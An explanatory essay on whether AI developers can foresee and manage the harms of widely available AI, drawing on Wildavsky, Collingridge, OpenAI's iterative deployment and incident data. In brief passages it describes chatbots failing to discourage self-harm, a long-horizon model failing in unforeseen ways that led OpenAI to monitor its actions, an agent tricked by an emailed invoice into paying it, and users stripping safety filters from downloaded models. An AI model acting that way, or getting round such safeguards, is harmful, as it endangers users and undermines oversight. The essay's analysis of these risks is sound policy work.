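# Will AI Developers Foresee the Consequences of Widely Available AI?

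## What exactly is the claim, and what would show it true or false?

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can then write text, produce images, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on their own. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such systems have reached billions of users since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Suppliers choose whether to make their models widely available, meaning that almost anyone can use them at low cost, and people disagree about how safe this is.

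A common defence of wide access to AI is that the companies, organisations and individuals who have it will notice when it does harm and deal with the harm before it becomes serious. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a version of this argument in a 2024 essay reported by TIME. He wrote that openness reduces unintentional harm by exposing flaws to scrutiny, and that governments and institutions with more computing power can keep malicious users with less of it in check. He returned to the theme in August 2026 in a longer essay, "The Future is for Everyone", which Reuters covered alongside the release of a new Meta model that people can run on their own machines.

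OpenAI also argues in *Built for broad benefit* that AI should be available to everyone, but it puts less weight on foresight. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it concedes that "prediction is hard" and recommends measuring the effects of AI in practice. In *Our principles*, it promises to err on the side of caution when uncertain and to relax constraints as evidence comes in. The claim would therefore still hold if a developer failed to predict a harm but caught it early.

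### Developers, deployers and users

A developer is whoever trains an AI model or builds a product on one. A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use, whether or not it built the system. A user is a person who uses the system directly.

Suppose a small firm rents a language model from OpenAI and turns it into a homework helper, which a school then gives to its pupils. OpenAI developed the model, the firm developed the product, the school is the deployer and the pupils are users. But the firm's programmers are both developers and users of OpenAI's model, and a hobbyist who downloads a model and retrains it at home is also both. "Developers will foresee the harm" can therefore refer to the safety staff of a few large companies, or to anyone who builds on or retrains a model.

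The law separates these people more sharply. Under the EU's AI Act, someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer (European Commission, *Article 3*). A person who retrains a general-purpose model takes on the legal duties of its provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Most adaptations use far less than that, so many people can alter a model without taking on the provider's duties.

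Harm can be deliberate or not. Misuse means deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm; Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, likewise leave out accidents and incompetent use. An unanticipated failure is harm from ordinary use that the responsible party had not described beforehand. A fraudster who clones a voice commits misuse. If the homework helper gives a despairing pupil dangerous advice, and the firm never considered that pupils might confide in it, that is an unanticipated failure. (The EU's phrase "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is broader. It covers any use outside the intended purpose that foreseeable human behaviour may produce, so the pupil's confidences could count.)

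### What the supplier can still do after release

People get access to AI mainly through an app, through an API (a paid interface that lets their own software send requests to the model), or by downloading the model's weights (the trained parameters that make it work). *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes helping more people use AI from helping more people develop it. An app mostly helps more people use AI, while an API and downloadable weights do both. The supplier also keeps very different amounts of control in the three cases.

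| Form of access | What the supplier can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Conversations on its own service | The model, filters and interface, for everyone at once | An account, a feature or the whole service |
| Paid interface (API) | Requests from customers' software, though often not the person behind them | The model, filters and usage limits, but not the customer's own product | A customer's access, or the model itself |
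| Downloadable weights | Almost nothing once a copy runs on someone else's machine | Future versions, which nobody has to adopt | Its own download page, but not existing copies |

People who study releases already know about this difference in control. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) described how cloud providers can track activity and enforce limits, and how hard it is to trace misuse of a downloaded model. A fix reaches every user of a hosted model but not every user of an open-weight one, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases irreversible in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. EU law counts disabling the use of a system as a "recall", but nobody can disable every copy of a model that strangers have saved.

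Safeguards are also easier to remove from a downloaded model. Anderljung and Hazell point out that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry, however. Some suppliers let API customers retrain a hosted model, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this can override the model's safeguards, even when the customer means no harm. People who can download a model may also be unable to run it on their own computers. The same paper puts the graphics chips needed to run Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at $200,000 or more, so many people would have to rent computers from a cloud company that knows who they are. Smaller models need much less hardware, and the one Meta released in August 2026 runs on a Mac or a PC with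 a single graphics card. A supplier can also lose control of a model without choosing to. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers and others it approved case by case, but someone leaked them within about a week.

### The claim in five steps

For wide access to be safe in the way the argument supposes, five things have to happen:

1. Someone with access to the system foresees a harm, or spots it once it has begun.
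2. That person can change something that would reduce it.
3. That person has a reason to make the change.
4. The change comes before serious damage.
5. Enough other people in the same position do the same.

If each of the five steps held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The argument would fail about four times in ten, even though each step looked sound.

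The 90% figure is invented, and the steps are not independent. If five steps each fail 10% of the time, the share of cases in which all five hold can be anywhere from 50%, if the failures never overlap, to 90%, if they always coincide. There is good reason to expect a lot of overlap. A task force of the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US body of computing researchers, argues in *Addressing Harms* (2024) that many bad effects of technology are "willfully unforeseen". Companies reward staff for writing code and for short-term benefits, so few people spend time on what could go wrong. Developers who have no reason to act on a harm also have no reason to look for it, so those two steps tend to fail together.

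Overlap pushes the joint figure above 59%, which helps the claim on average. But it also makes failures cluster where there are externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those who decide and benefit. CCC gives the example of automated mortgage approval, where lenders understood how it would raise their profits but not how it could widen inequality in who gets a loan. The form of access also links the steps. A company that spots a flaw in its own app can usually fix it for everybody that day, but the publisher of an open-weight model may spot the same flaw just as early and have no way to repair the copies already in use. The power to change things, the timing and the number of people who act then all get worse together.

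Catching harms after release makes the claim more likely to be true. Suppose developers foresee only half of all harms, but they or their users catch four-fifths of the rest soon after release. The first step then holds for 90% of harms (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8). This is the hope behind iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems and learning from each. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse Chain" with points where people can intervene before the misuse, while the harm spreads, and afterwards. A supplier can restrict who gets a capability, a social network can slow the spread of fakes, and a court can punish the person who made them.

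How much this helps depends on the harm. A company can refund a customer whom its chatbot misled, but it cannot do anything comparable for a family after a suicide. In that case, late detection helps only people who might otherwise be harmed later. The benefit also depends on how many people must act. One diligent supplier can correct a fault in a hosted model, but if a single malicious user can cause a harm alone, everyone else's good conduct does little to reduce it.

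### Four outcomes

Cases fall into four groups, based on three separate questions: whether anyone foresaw the harm, whether anyone acted, and whether they acted in time.

- Foreseen and prevented: a responsible party described the kind of harm beforehand, and action stopped it or kept it small.
- Foreseen but not prevented: the description existed, but nobody acted, or the action was too weak or too late.
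- Not foreseen: the harm came without any such description. This includes misuse as well as unanticipated failures.
- False alarm: someone predicted a harm that did not occur, or that occurred on a much smaller scale.

A prediction should count as foresight only if it is specific enough for someone to act on. Otherwise, a company that warns of "harmful content" could be said to have foreseen nearly everything. It also matters who made the prediction. CCC observes that affected communities can easily see many harms that the makers of a technology miss. Such harms are foreseeable, though the developer did not foresee them, and CCC holds developers responsible for what they should have foreseen.

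It is also hard to tell a prevented harm from a false alarm, because in both cases little or nothing happens. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If no biological attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the danger may have been slight even without them. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence of attempts, such as blocked requests, or a comparison with similar models that lack the safeguards.

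### Why counting incidents is not enough

Listing everything that has gone wrong would be a weak test of the claim. Several public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from news reports, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes together how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use does harm. Missing data then looks like an absence of harm, and failed attacks go unreported.

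Their worked example concerns Americans who turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They estimate that the number of these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went badly fell from roughly 60% to 33%, even though the number rose by two-thirds. These figures are rough because they extend OpenAI's data about ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty, their model gave a 59% weight to the view that use had grown while harm per use fell, 10% to the view that harm per use had risen, and the rest to "unclassifiable".

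A broader comparison gives a similar result. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines news reports, lawsuits and companies' own moderation figures into an index of incidents, and compares it with an index of use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew almost fourfold and use about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The researchers recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two data sources each time, and it fell in 44 of them. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the paper openly lists the weaknesses of its data: there are only three yearly data points, the first year has gaps, and the index counts banned accounts, so stricter policing looks like more harm. The ratio also doesn't measure severity, and the paper reports that the worst incidents have become more serious, from an invented refund policy in 2022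 to wrongful-death cases in 2025.

Both sides can cite these numbers. A person deciding whether to use a chatbot cares about harm per use, but total harm also matters when a society decides how widely to spread one, and total harm rose.

Incident counts leave out harms that somebody prevented. Aviation has a mature system for staff to confidentially report near misses, the failures that someone catches in time, but health-care AI and content moderation have less standardised equivalents, according to *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026). Prevented harms are successes that the claim predicts, so someone who relies on an incident list alone will judge developers' foresight too harshly. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and read a blank record as evidence of safety, which Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn against in *AI Incident Monitoring through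 a Public Health Lens*.

Abraham and colleagues found much better data in one field, self-driving cars. Companies that test them on public roads in California must report their collisions, and the state also has figures for the miles they drive, so anyone can work out a collision rate. Chatbots, image generators and AI agents have no comparable record of use, so the claim has to be tested against dated case histories that show what the responsible party wrote before release, what it changed and when, and when the damage came. The claim gains support if early warnings regularly led to changes before serious damage occurred, and if total harm stayed low while use grew. It loses support if warnings existed but nobody with the power to act did so, or if the people in charge first learned of the harm from its victims.

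## Why might wide access help people notice and manage harms?

Most people who favour wide access argue that it helps society learn to correct AI's faults, and few of them think that AI companies can foresee its consequences. They say that people who use a system in thousands of different places will find its faults sooner than a few experts could imagine them, and that a society with practice in correcting faults will be safer than one that tries to avoid them all. The argument is older than modern AI. Its fullest version comes from Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley who wrote about nuclear power, industrial chemicals and injury law.

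### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, as when a regulator keeps a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest" (quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book). It grows out of trial and error, in which many people try things on a small scale, some fail, and the others learn from the failures.

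Wildavsky usually preferred resilience, mainly because anticipation requires so much knowledge. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that to anticipate a harm, a regulator has to know what it will be like, how probable it is, and whether a remedy exists that will not make things worse. Resilience depends instead on general resources, such as wealth, knowledge and good communications, that people can use on whatever problem arises. Wildavsky gave the example of a 1971 earthquake in Los Angeles that killed few people and one of similar strength the next year in Managua, a much poorer city, that killed far more.

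Wildavsky also thought that too much anticipation makes people less safe. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he pointed out that people can imagine endlessly more evils than have occurred. Guarding against all of them uses up the money and skill that people would need for a danger nobody imagined. It also raises costs until small firms cannot compete, leaving a few large organisations to respond to every surprise in the same way, and probably too late. Fewer trials also leave more errors uncorrected, because first models are rarely reliable and engineers remove the bugs as they gain experience.

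The same thing can also often both endanger and protect people. A regulator who blocks a drug because it injures some patients may also keep it from saving others. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of Wildavsky's book, describes this "axiom of connectedness" and a "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks. Wildavsky found support for the rule in C. S. Holling's observation that ecosystems under constant disturbance cope with extreme weather better than those in mild, steady climates. Applied to AI, the rule suggests that a society will handle a large chatbot failure better if it has already lived through many small ones.

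Wildavsky did accept some anticipation. According to Short, he favoured it where people can both predict a danger and know what to do about it, and leaned towards resilience if either was missing. In the 1979 letter he said he would guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and he warned that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond. He added that he would want to limit nuclear power if it threatened to dominate the energy industry, because resilience depends on variety. Wide access to AI does not guarantee that variety. When hundreds of millions of people use one company's model, a flaw in it reaches all of them at once.

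Wildavsky argued that society keeps getting safer even as it introduces new hazards, so the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short objected that many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, partly through public health monitoring. That monitoring might not have existed if governments had anticipated as little as Wildavsky wanted. Short also thought that Wildavsky cared too little about who suffers from other people's errors, and that he trusted companies to look past their short-term interests when they often don't.

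Katzman's review of *Searching for Safety* was friendlier but also concluded that good risk management needs both strategies. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) compared resilience with conventional risk analysis for threats that are unknown or impossible to quantify, and found the two approaches about equally suitable. This counts against the common reply that resilience must be the better choice for such threats, so uncertainty about AI is not enough reason to rely on trial and error.

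### When trial and error works

People learn from an error only if they can see the harm and connect it to its cause. The harm also has to show up soon, while few people are exposed. It has to be survivable, and people must be able to reverse it or at least stop it. Someone must also be able to correct the cause.

Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, roughly met these conditions. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that the chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations and that its developers had evidently not expected anyone to chat with it for more than a few turns. Users could see the problem on their screens, the chatbot was not making important decisions, and Microsoft ran the model on its own machines and could change it.

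Narayanan and Kapoor note that people blame social media's recommendation algorithms for many social ills, but that it is extremely hard to attribute a particular harm to the algorithms, and researchers still disagree about the evidence. When a car's brakes fail, by contrast, investigators can usually trace the crash to the manufacturer, whose reputation suffers at once.

Delay in fixing a harmful product matters more when use is growing. As an invented example, suppose a product has a million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each week. If its maker notices and fixes the fault after two weeks, about 20 people will have been harmed. If that takes two years, the number is about 1,040, or about 5,600 if the number of users doubles every six months. Learning from mistakes is therefore riskier when harms are slow to appear and use grows quickly. Short wrote that lawsuits over latent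 injuries, which surface years after exposure, had done little to deter companies.

Some harms are also too severe to manage by trial and error. If a terrorist used AI to make a pandemic virus, developers could add better safeguards to the next model, but that wouldn't undo the harm. Wildavsky's argument is about the average effect of many small errors, so it gives little help with a single error big enough to outweigh them all.

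### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

The best-known application of this reasoning to AI is OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare is to practise, so OpenAI treated weak systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, and at first withheld its text generator GPT-2. It now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last. In that case, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safer, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

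OpenAI gives three purposes for iterative deployment: to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits into people's hands. It does not list foresight as a purpose. OpenAI says it does not assume it can predict every problem from theory, and admits, "We don't even have all the questions." It recommends iterative deployment partly because developers won't foresee every harm, so the practice is not proof that they will foresee harms.

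The argument depends on progress being continuous, but progress can be continuous by one measure and not by another. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, and a model has to get all of them right. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it completes about one project in a thousand. At 80% per step it completes about one in nine, and at 95% about three in five. A developer could therefore see steady improvement on single steps while the completion rate stayed near zero for a long time and then rose sharply. Earlier releases would have given little practice in dealing with completed projects. OpenAI allows for some of this. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive", and it looks for dangerous abilities in closed tests before they cause harm outside.

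Developers can also deploy a model without making it widely available. OpenAI says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit the model to trusted users, confine it to a restricted setting, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. It also says that anyone who shares the weights of increasingly capable models should consider how a malicious person could modify them.

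OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting a limited group inside the company use a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that this "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is good evidence that real use reveals failures that tests miss. But the people who found the failures were inside the company, and OpenAI could switch the model off, so the episode supports releasing in stages much more than releasing to everyone.

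OpenAI went further on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of its founders, argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Altman added that the limits could rise as people gain confidence in the safety measures, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

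This leaves the 2025 argument in place, and a company could respect such limits while giving everybody access to the models below them. But at the frontier, the new proposal requires safeguards to exist before anyone takes the step, whereas under iterative deployment developers use experience with one system to build the safeguards for the next. In Wildavsky's terms, OpenAI has added anticipation for the errors it thinks people might not recover from. Anthropic, a rival developer, moved in the same direction that day. Landymore reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

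### What users and outside examiners can see

Users often know things that no developer could. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a fraudster's email tricks an employee into giving away a password. A model asked to draft a persuasive email lacks the information needed to distinguish marketing from phishing. Email filters, web browsers and well-trained employees are better placed to stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want people to exercise control at the lowest level possible, which usually means relying on the deployer or user before the model's developer or the government.

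This argument is part of a broader position. "AI as Normal Technology" describes AI as a tool, like electricity or the internet, that will transform society over decades and that people can keep under control without drastic policies. The paper accepts that AI will do harm. It argues that people cannot identify most risks before deployment, and that governments should put resilience first.

Epic built a tool to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and found it accurate in internal tests. But one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognized. In real hospitals, Narayanan and Kapoor report, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. This fits the argument that real use exposes faults that testing hides. However,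 the people using a system are much better placed to notice what it does wrong than what it fails to do. Any doctor could notice a false alert, but a missed case produced no alert, so somebody had to compare the tool's output with patients' later diagnoses to count the misses.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples are also evidence both for and against the need for wide access. Google seemingly never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures before releasing it, and they describe such failures as extremely obvious in hindsight. The public found the problem quickly, but Google might also have found it with a few more hours of testing.

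Supporters of open-weight models add that outsiders should be able to examine the model itself. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that such scrutiny makes open models safer, and Yann LeCun publicly took the same side while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, Prakash (2026) argues from India that open models are a matter of security and national independence there. He regards developers' claims that a model is too dangerous to release as self-serving. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers will have the deep access that safety research requires.

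Wide access lets more people look for flaws, which makes finding them more likely. If one examiner has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, 300 working independently have about a 95% chance that at least one will find it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But they can only find flaws in what they can examine. A researcher with a copy of the weights can study how the model works, but can't see what other people ask their own copies to do. The company behind a hosted model can see patterns across conversations that outsiders can't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this trade-off, noting that open models may help research on risks, while proprietary ones may make it easier to monitor how people use them.

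Some of the people who examine an open model are criminals, who have good reason to keep the faults they find secret. The publisher also can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so openness helps more with finding faults than with fixing them.

### Whether suppliers gain from being careful

Finding a fault doesn't help much if the people who learn of it have no reason to correct it. Optimists often answer that suppliers want to keep their customers and avoid lawsuits. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, describes the view that competition will naturally reward safety, and acknowledges that "there is something to this argument".

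Self-driving cars provide the best evidence that safety can help a company succeed commercially. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies and think that safety helped cause commercial success. Waymo, which reportedly expanded cautiously and had a strong safety culture, became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety results, lost its licence and headed for closure. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as test drivers, faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. But four companies are a small sample, and regulation affected the outcomes as well as the market. A regulator revoked Cruise's licence, and all four companies faced that threat.

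The same essay lists industries where companies competed by cutting safety, including clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines. Customers and workers could not easily judge how safe the products and workplaces were, so companies could leave others to bear the harm from poor safety until regulation made companies responsible for it. Kolt (2024) expects AI to follow this pattern, because leading AI labs are under pressure to outpace one another and are unlikely to bear the harm their systems do to society.

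Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI who generally favours wide access, writes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that programmers already have little financial incentive to fix security bugs. A bug costs its developer nothing until someone exploits it, he writes, and even then the losses often fall on other people. New features earn money directly, so programmers spend their time on those.

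Optimists also disagree about liability. Wildavsky complained that American courts held companies liable even when they were not at fault, which drove up insurance costs and kept useful products off the market. This complaint surprised Katzman, who thought compensation could make people more willing to accept a risky technology. Compensation also spreads the cost of accidents that would otherwise fall on a few victims. For learning by trial and error to be fair as well as effective, someone has to compensate the people it harms.

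### Time for institutions to adapt

Releasing AI gradually is supposed to let laws, schools and companies adjust before the stakes get too high. Narayanan and Kapoor think society will have a good deal of time to adjust, because using a new technology well takes much longer than inventing it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals and other places where errors can do serious harm tend to adopt new technology especially slowly.

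But these delays slow down organisations, and many harms occur outside them. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. People in despair can also turn to a chatbot without waiting, as the rapid growth in conversations about suicide showed. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the first essay, adds that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

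Institutions also have to use the time they get. Barak contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow one to climate change, and does not assume that society would use even a deliberate pause in AI development to adapt. He fears that AI may look more like climate change, with harms that are diffuse, gradual and politically disputed. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the capacity to govern very powerful AI, so they can't wait until such AI exists to start.

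Resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and local authorities to work together, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that the US federal government is not known for being good at this. As of May 2026, they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that people on all sides of the debate support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Gradual release cannot improve safety much if the institutions that are supposed to be adapting fail to do so.

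### The same tools for defenders

Wide access helps defenders as well as attackers. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found security flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them for free, but Narayanan and Kapoor say defenders have benefited more because they have deeper access to their own systems and can fix the flaws they find before criminals exploit them. Both writers worry that if developers made models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose that help while determined attackers trained their own models.

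Barak also expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers. It makes bugs easier to fix, and it could give a small hospital the equivalent of a round-the-clock security team. But he says attackers may adopt the tools first. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar period in the internet's history, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and even a free tool would not help a school that has nobody to run it.

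The case is weaker for biological weapons. Barak and the two Princeton researchers point out that an attacker needs materials and equipment as well as information, so defenders can also intervene elsewhere, such as at companies that make DNA to order. But defenders can't protect people as quickly as they can patch software, because vaccines and protective equipment take time to produce and distribute. Barak says he is less sure whether attack or defence has the advantage here than in cybersecurity.

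### Where optimists would still restrict access

Restrictions also have drawbacks, which is partly why people who take these dangers seriously may still favour wide access. Barak fears that a few people or governments will control the best AI. He argues that restrictions should be "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks", and opposes broad ones based on hypothetical dangers. He sees a model's refusal to answer questions about biological weapons as one way to gain time, because open models keep improving and will eventually supply the same information. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting access gains a few months at most. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), written after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed governments, warns that tight control over such models could draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable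 systems.

Barak's rule works best for dangers that experts already know how to test for. A company can measure whether a model helps a novice with laboratory work. It is much harder to measure in advance whether a chatbot will deepen somebody's delusions over several months, and a developer who waits for a reliable measurement may get one only after people have been harmed. The rule protects people from restrictions based on speculation, but it also delays action on real harms that are hard to measure.

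Barak's defence of wide access supports an app or a monitored paid interface that almost anyone can use more than it supports downloadable weights. He asks readers to imagine a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model for a secret operation. The officer has little to lose by trying if the worst outcome is a refusal, but trying becomes dangerous if the company might detect the plan and expose it. That deterrent works only while the model runs on the company's computers, since an officer who downloads the weights can work unobserved. Barak also says that failures can more easily go unnoticed in closed settings, such as a laboratory or an intelligence agency, than in a service with "millions of eyeballs" on it.

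Narayanan and Kapoor support open releases, but more cautiously than other forms of resilience. They recommend many of those forms whatever AI turns out to be like, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and rules for reporting accidents. They put open models in a separate group of measures that would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise policymakers to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once it has been openly released, so open release depends more than any other form of wide access on judging the dangers correctly beforehand.

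## Why are the uses of a general capability hard to foresee, and which methods help?

Dangers are hard to foresee for reasons older than AI. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five causes to explain why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody expected. *That’s important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses these causes to interpret its interviews with 20 computer scientists.

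### Merton's five causes

The most obvious cause is ignorance. One interviewee put a prototype language system online, expecting few people to try it. Members of the public then sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail.

People can also have the relevant facts but reason badly from them, which Merton called error. The developers of Epic's sepsis tool had plenty of data, but their tests gave the tool credit for cases that doctors had already recognised.

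Sometimes people want an immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow. An assistant professor of machine learning told Do and colleagues of an urge to skip such questions and "keep going" until the results were in. The same can happen when people feel bound by their basic values to act on a principle, whatever the consequences. Volunteers who wrote open-source software for deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) told other researchers that they felt unable to control its uses, because open source means letting anyone use the code.

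Finally, a prediction can change what it predicts. Merton's example was Karl Marx's forecast that workers would grow ever more miserable, which encouraged them to organise and so helped prevent that misery. Likewise, in 2025 AI developers added safeguards to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. If these safeguards prevent attacks, the fear that prompted them may look mistaken.

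More research should reduce ignorance and error, but it helps less with immediate interest and basic values, where people might have seen the result if they had looked. This is why Do and colleagues separate "unanticipated" consequences from "unintended" ones, since a company can fully expect a side effect without intending it. They cite Parvin and Pollock, who warn that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to escape responsibility for things anyone could have foreseen.

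### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people can still control a technology while it is new, but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, control has become slow and expensive. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the passage to AI.

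A technology gets harder to change partly because people have spent money on it and partly because they have got used to it. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) points out that users build social practices around a product. If a school has reorganised its homework around a chatbot, withdrawing the chatbot means reorganising the homework again. Generative AI seems to fit this pattern so far. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that the rollout of generative AI outpaced policy, and that many risks became apparent only after systems were in wide use.

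Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast a technology's effects well. To deal with the dilemma, he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct (Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He wanted societies to keep several options open, prefer many small units over a few large ones, and continue monitoring established technologies. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

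AI's results on this test are mixed. Training the largest models takes enormous capital and specialised data centres, but a company can alter a hosted model in a day, which is rarely possible with a nuclear reactor. Models with downloadable weights are much harder to change after release. Even a hosted model can become hard to change if thousands of other products depend on it.

Collingridge also described how forecasts can entrench a technology. Energy planners assumed high growth in demand and built power stations to meet it. Consumers then used more energy because it was plentiful, so the forecast came true. He called this the "hedging circle". It is the reverse of Merton's self-defeating prediction, and it makes the alternatives look riskier than they are. Genus and Stirling say competition has a similar effect, because rivals concentrate on improving the same design and stop exploring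 others.

Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge wanted affected people to have a say in correcting a technology, but did not explain how to identify them beforehand or how to make sure that powerful interests would listen. Other critics think he distinguished too sharply between a technology's early and late stages, because people can also adjust it while it is developing. Iterative deployment is an attempt to make such adjustments.

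*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes a different approach, in which researchers predict several possible futures as early as they can. They would ask which future is most likely if nobody regulates the technology, and which rules the people living in it would accept. Debate about how driverless cars should behave in unavoidable crashes, for instance, began early. But everybody knew what a driverless car was for, and it is much harder to imagine the future of a technology when nobody has decided how to use it.

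### What a general-purpose model adds

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* argues that Collingridge identified when knowledge is missing but didn't explain why. It proposes that the knowledge exists but is spread among many people, none of whom has enough of it to act on. In the earlier homework helper example, OpenAI knows how its model behaves, the firm knows how its product works and the school knows which pupils are struggling. Each may therefore fail to foresee a harm that depends on the model, the product and the pupils together.

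This problem gets worse as a system's uses multiply. Even fairly narrow systems end up being used in ways their makers did not plan. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) gives the example of programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Developers first built them to assess product reviews, and other people later used them to predict suicidal intent. Misreading a review does little harm, so a developer might reasonably have accepted an error rate that would be intolerable in predicting suicidal intent.

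Those programs did one thing, whereas a large language model can do thousands, and users keep adding more. Suppose a model can connect to 20 outside tools, such as email, a web browser or a payment service, and users can switch on any combination of them. That allows about a million combinations (2²⁰), even before anyone retrains the model or links it to a second one. Most are harmless, and testers can group similar ones, but some dangers appear only when tools are used together. A model that only reads email can't lose anyone's money, and a model that only makes payments may be safe if its owner types every instruction. A model that does both might pay a fraudulent invoice that arrives by email.

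Rare failures are also easy to miss in testing. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A service with 10 million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Targeted tests can be much better than random ones at finding such failures, but testers have to know what to target.

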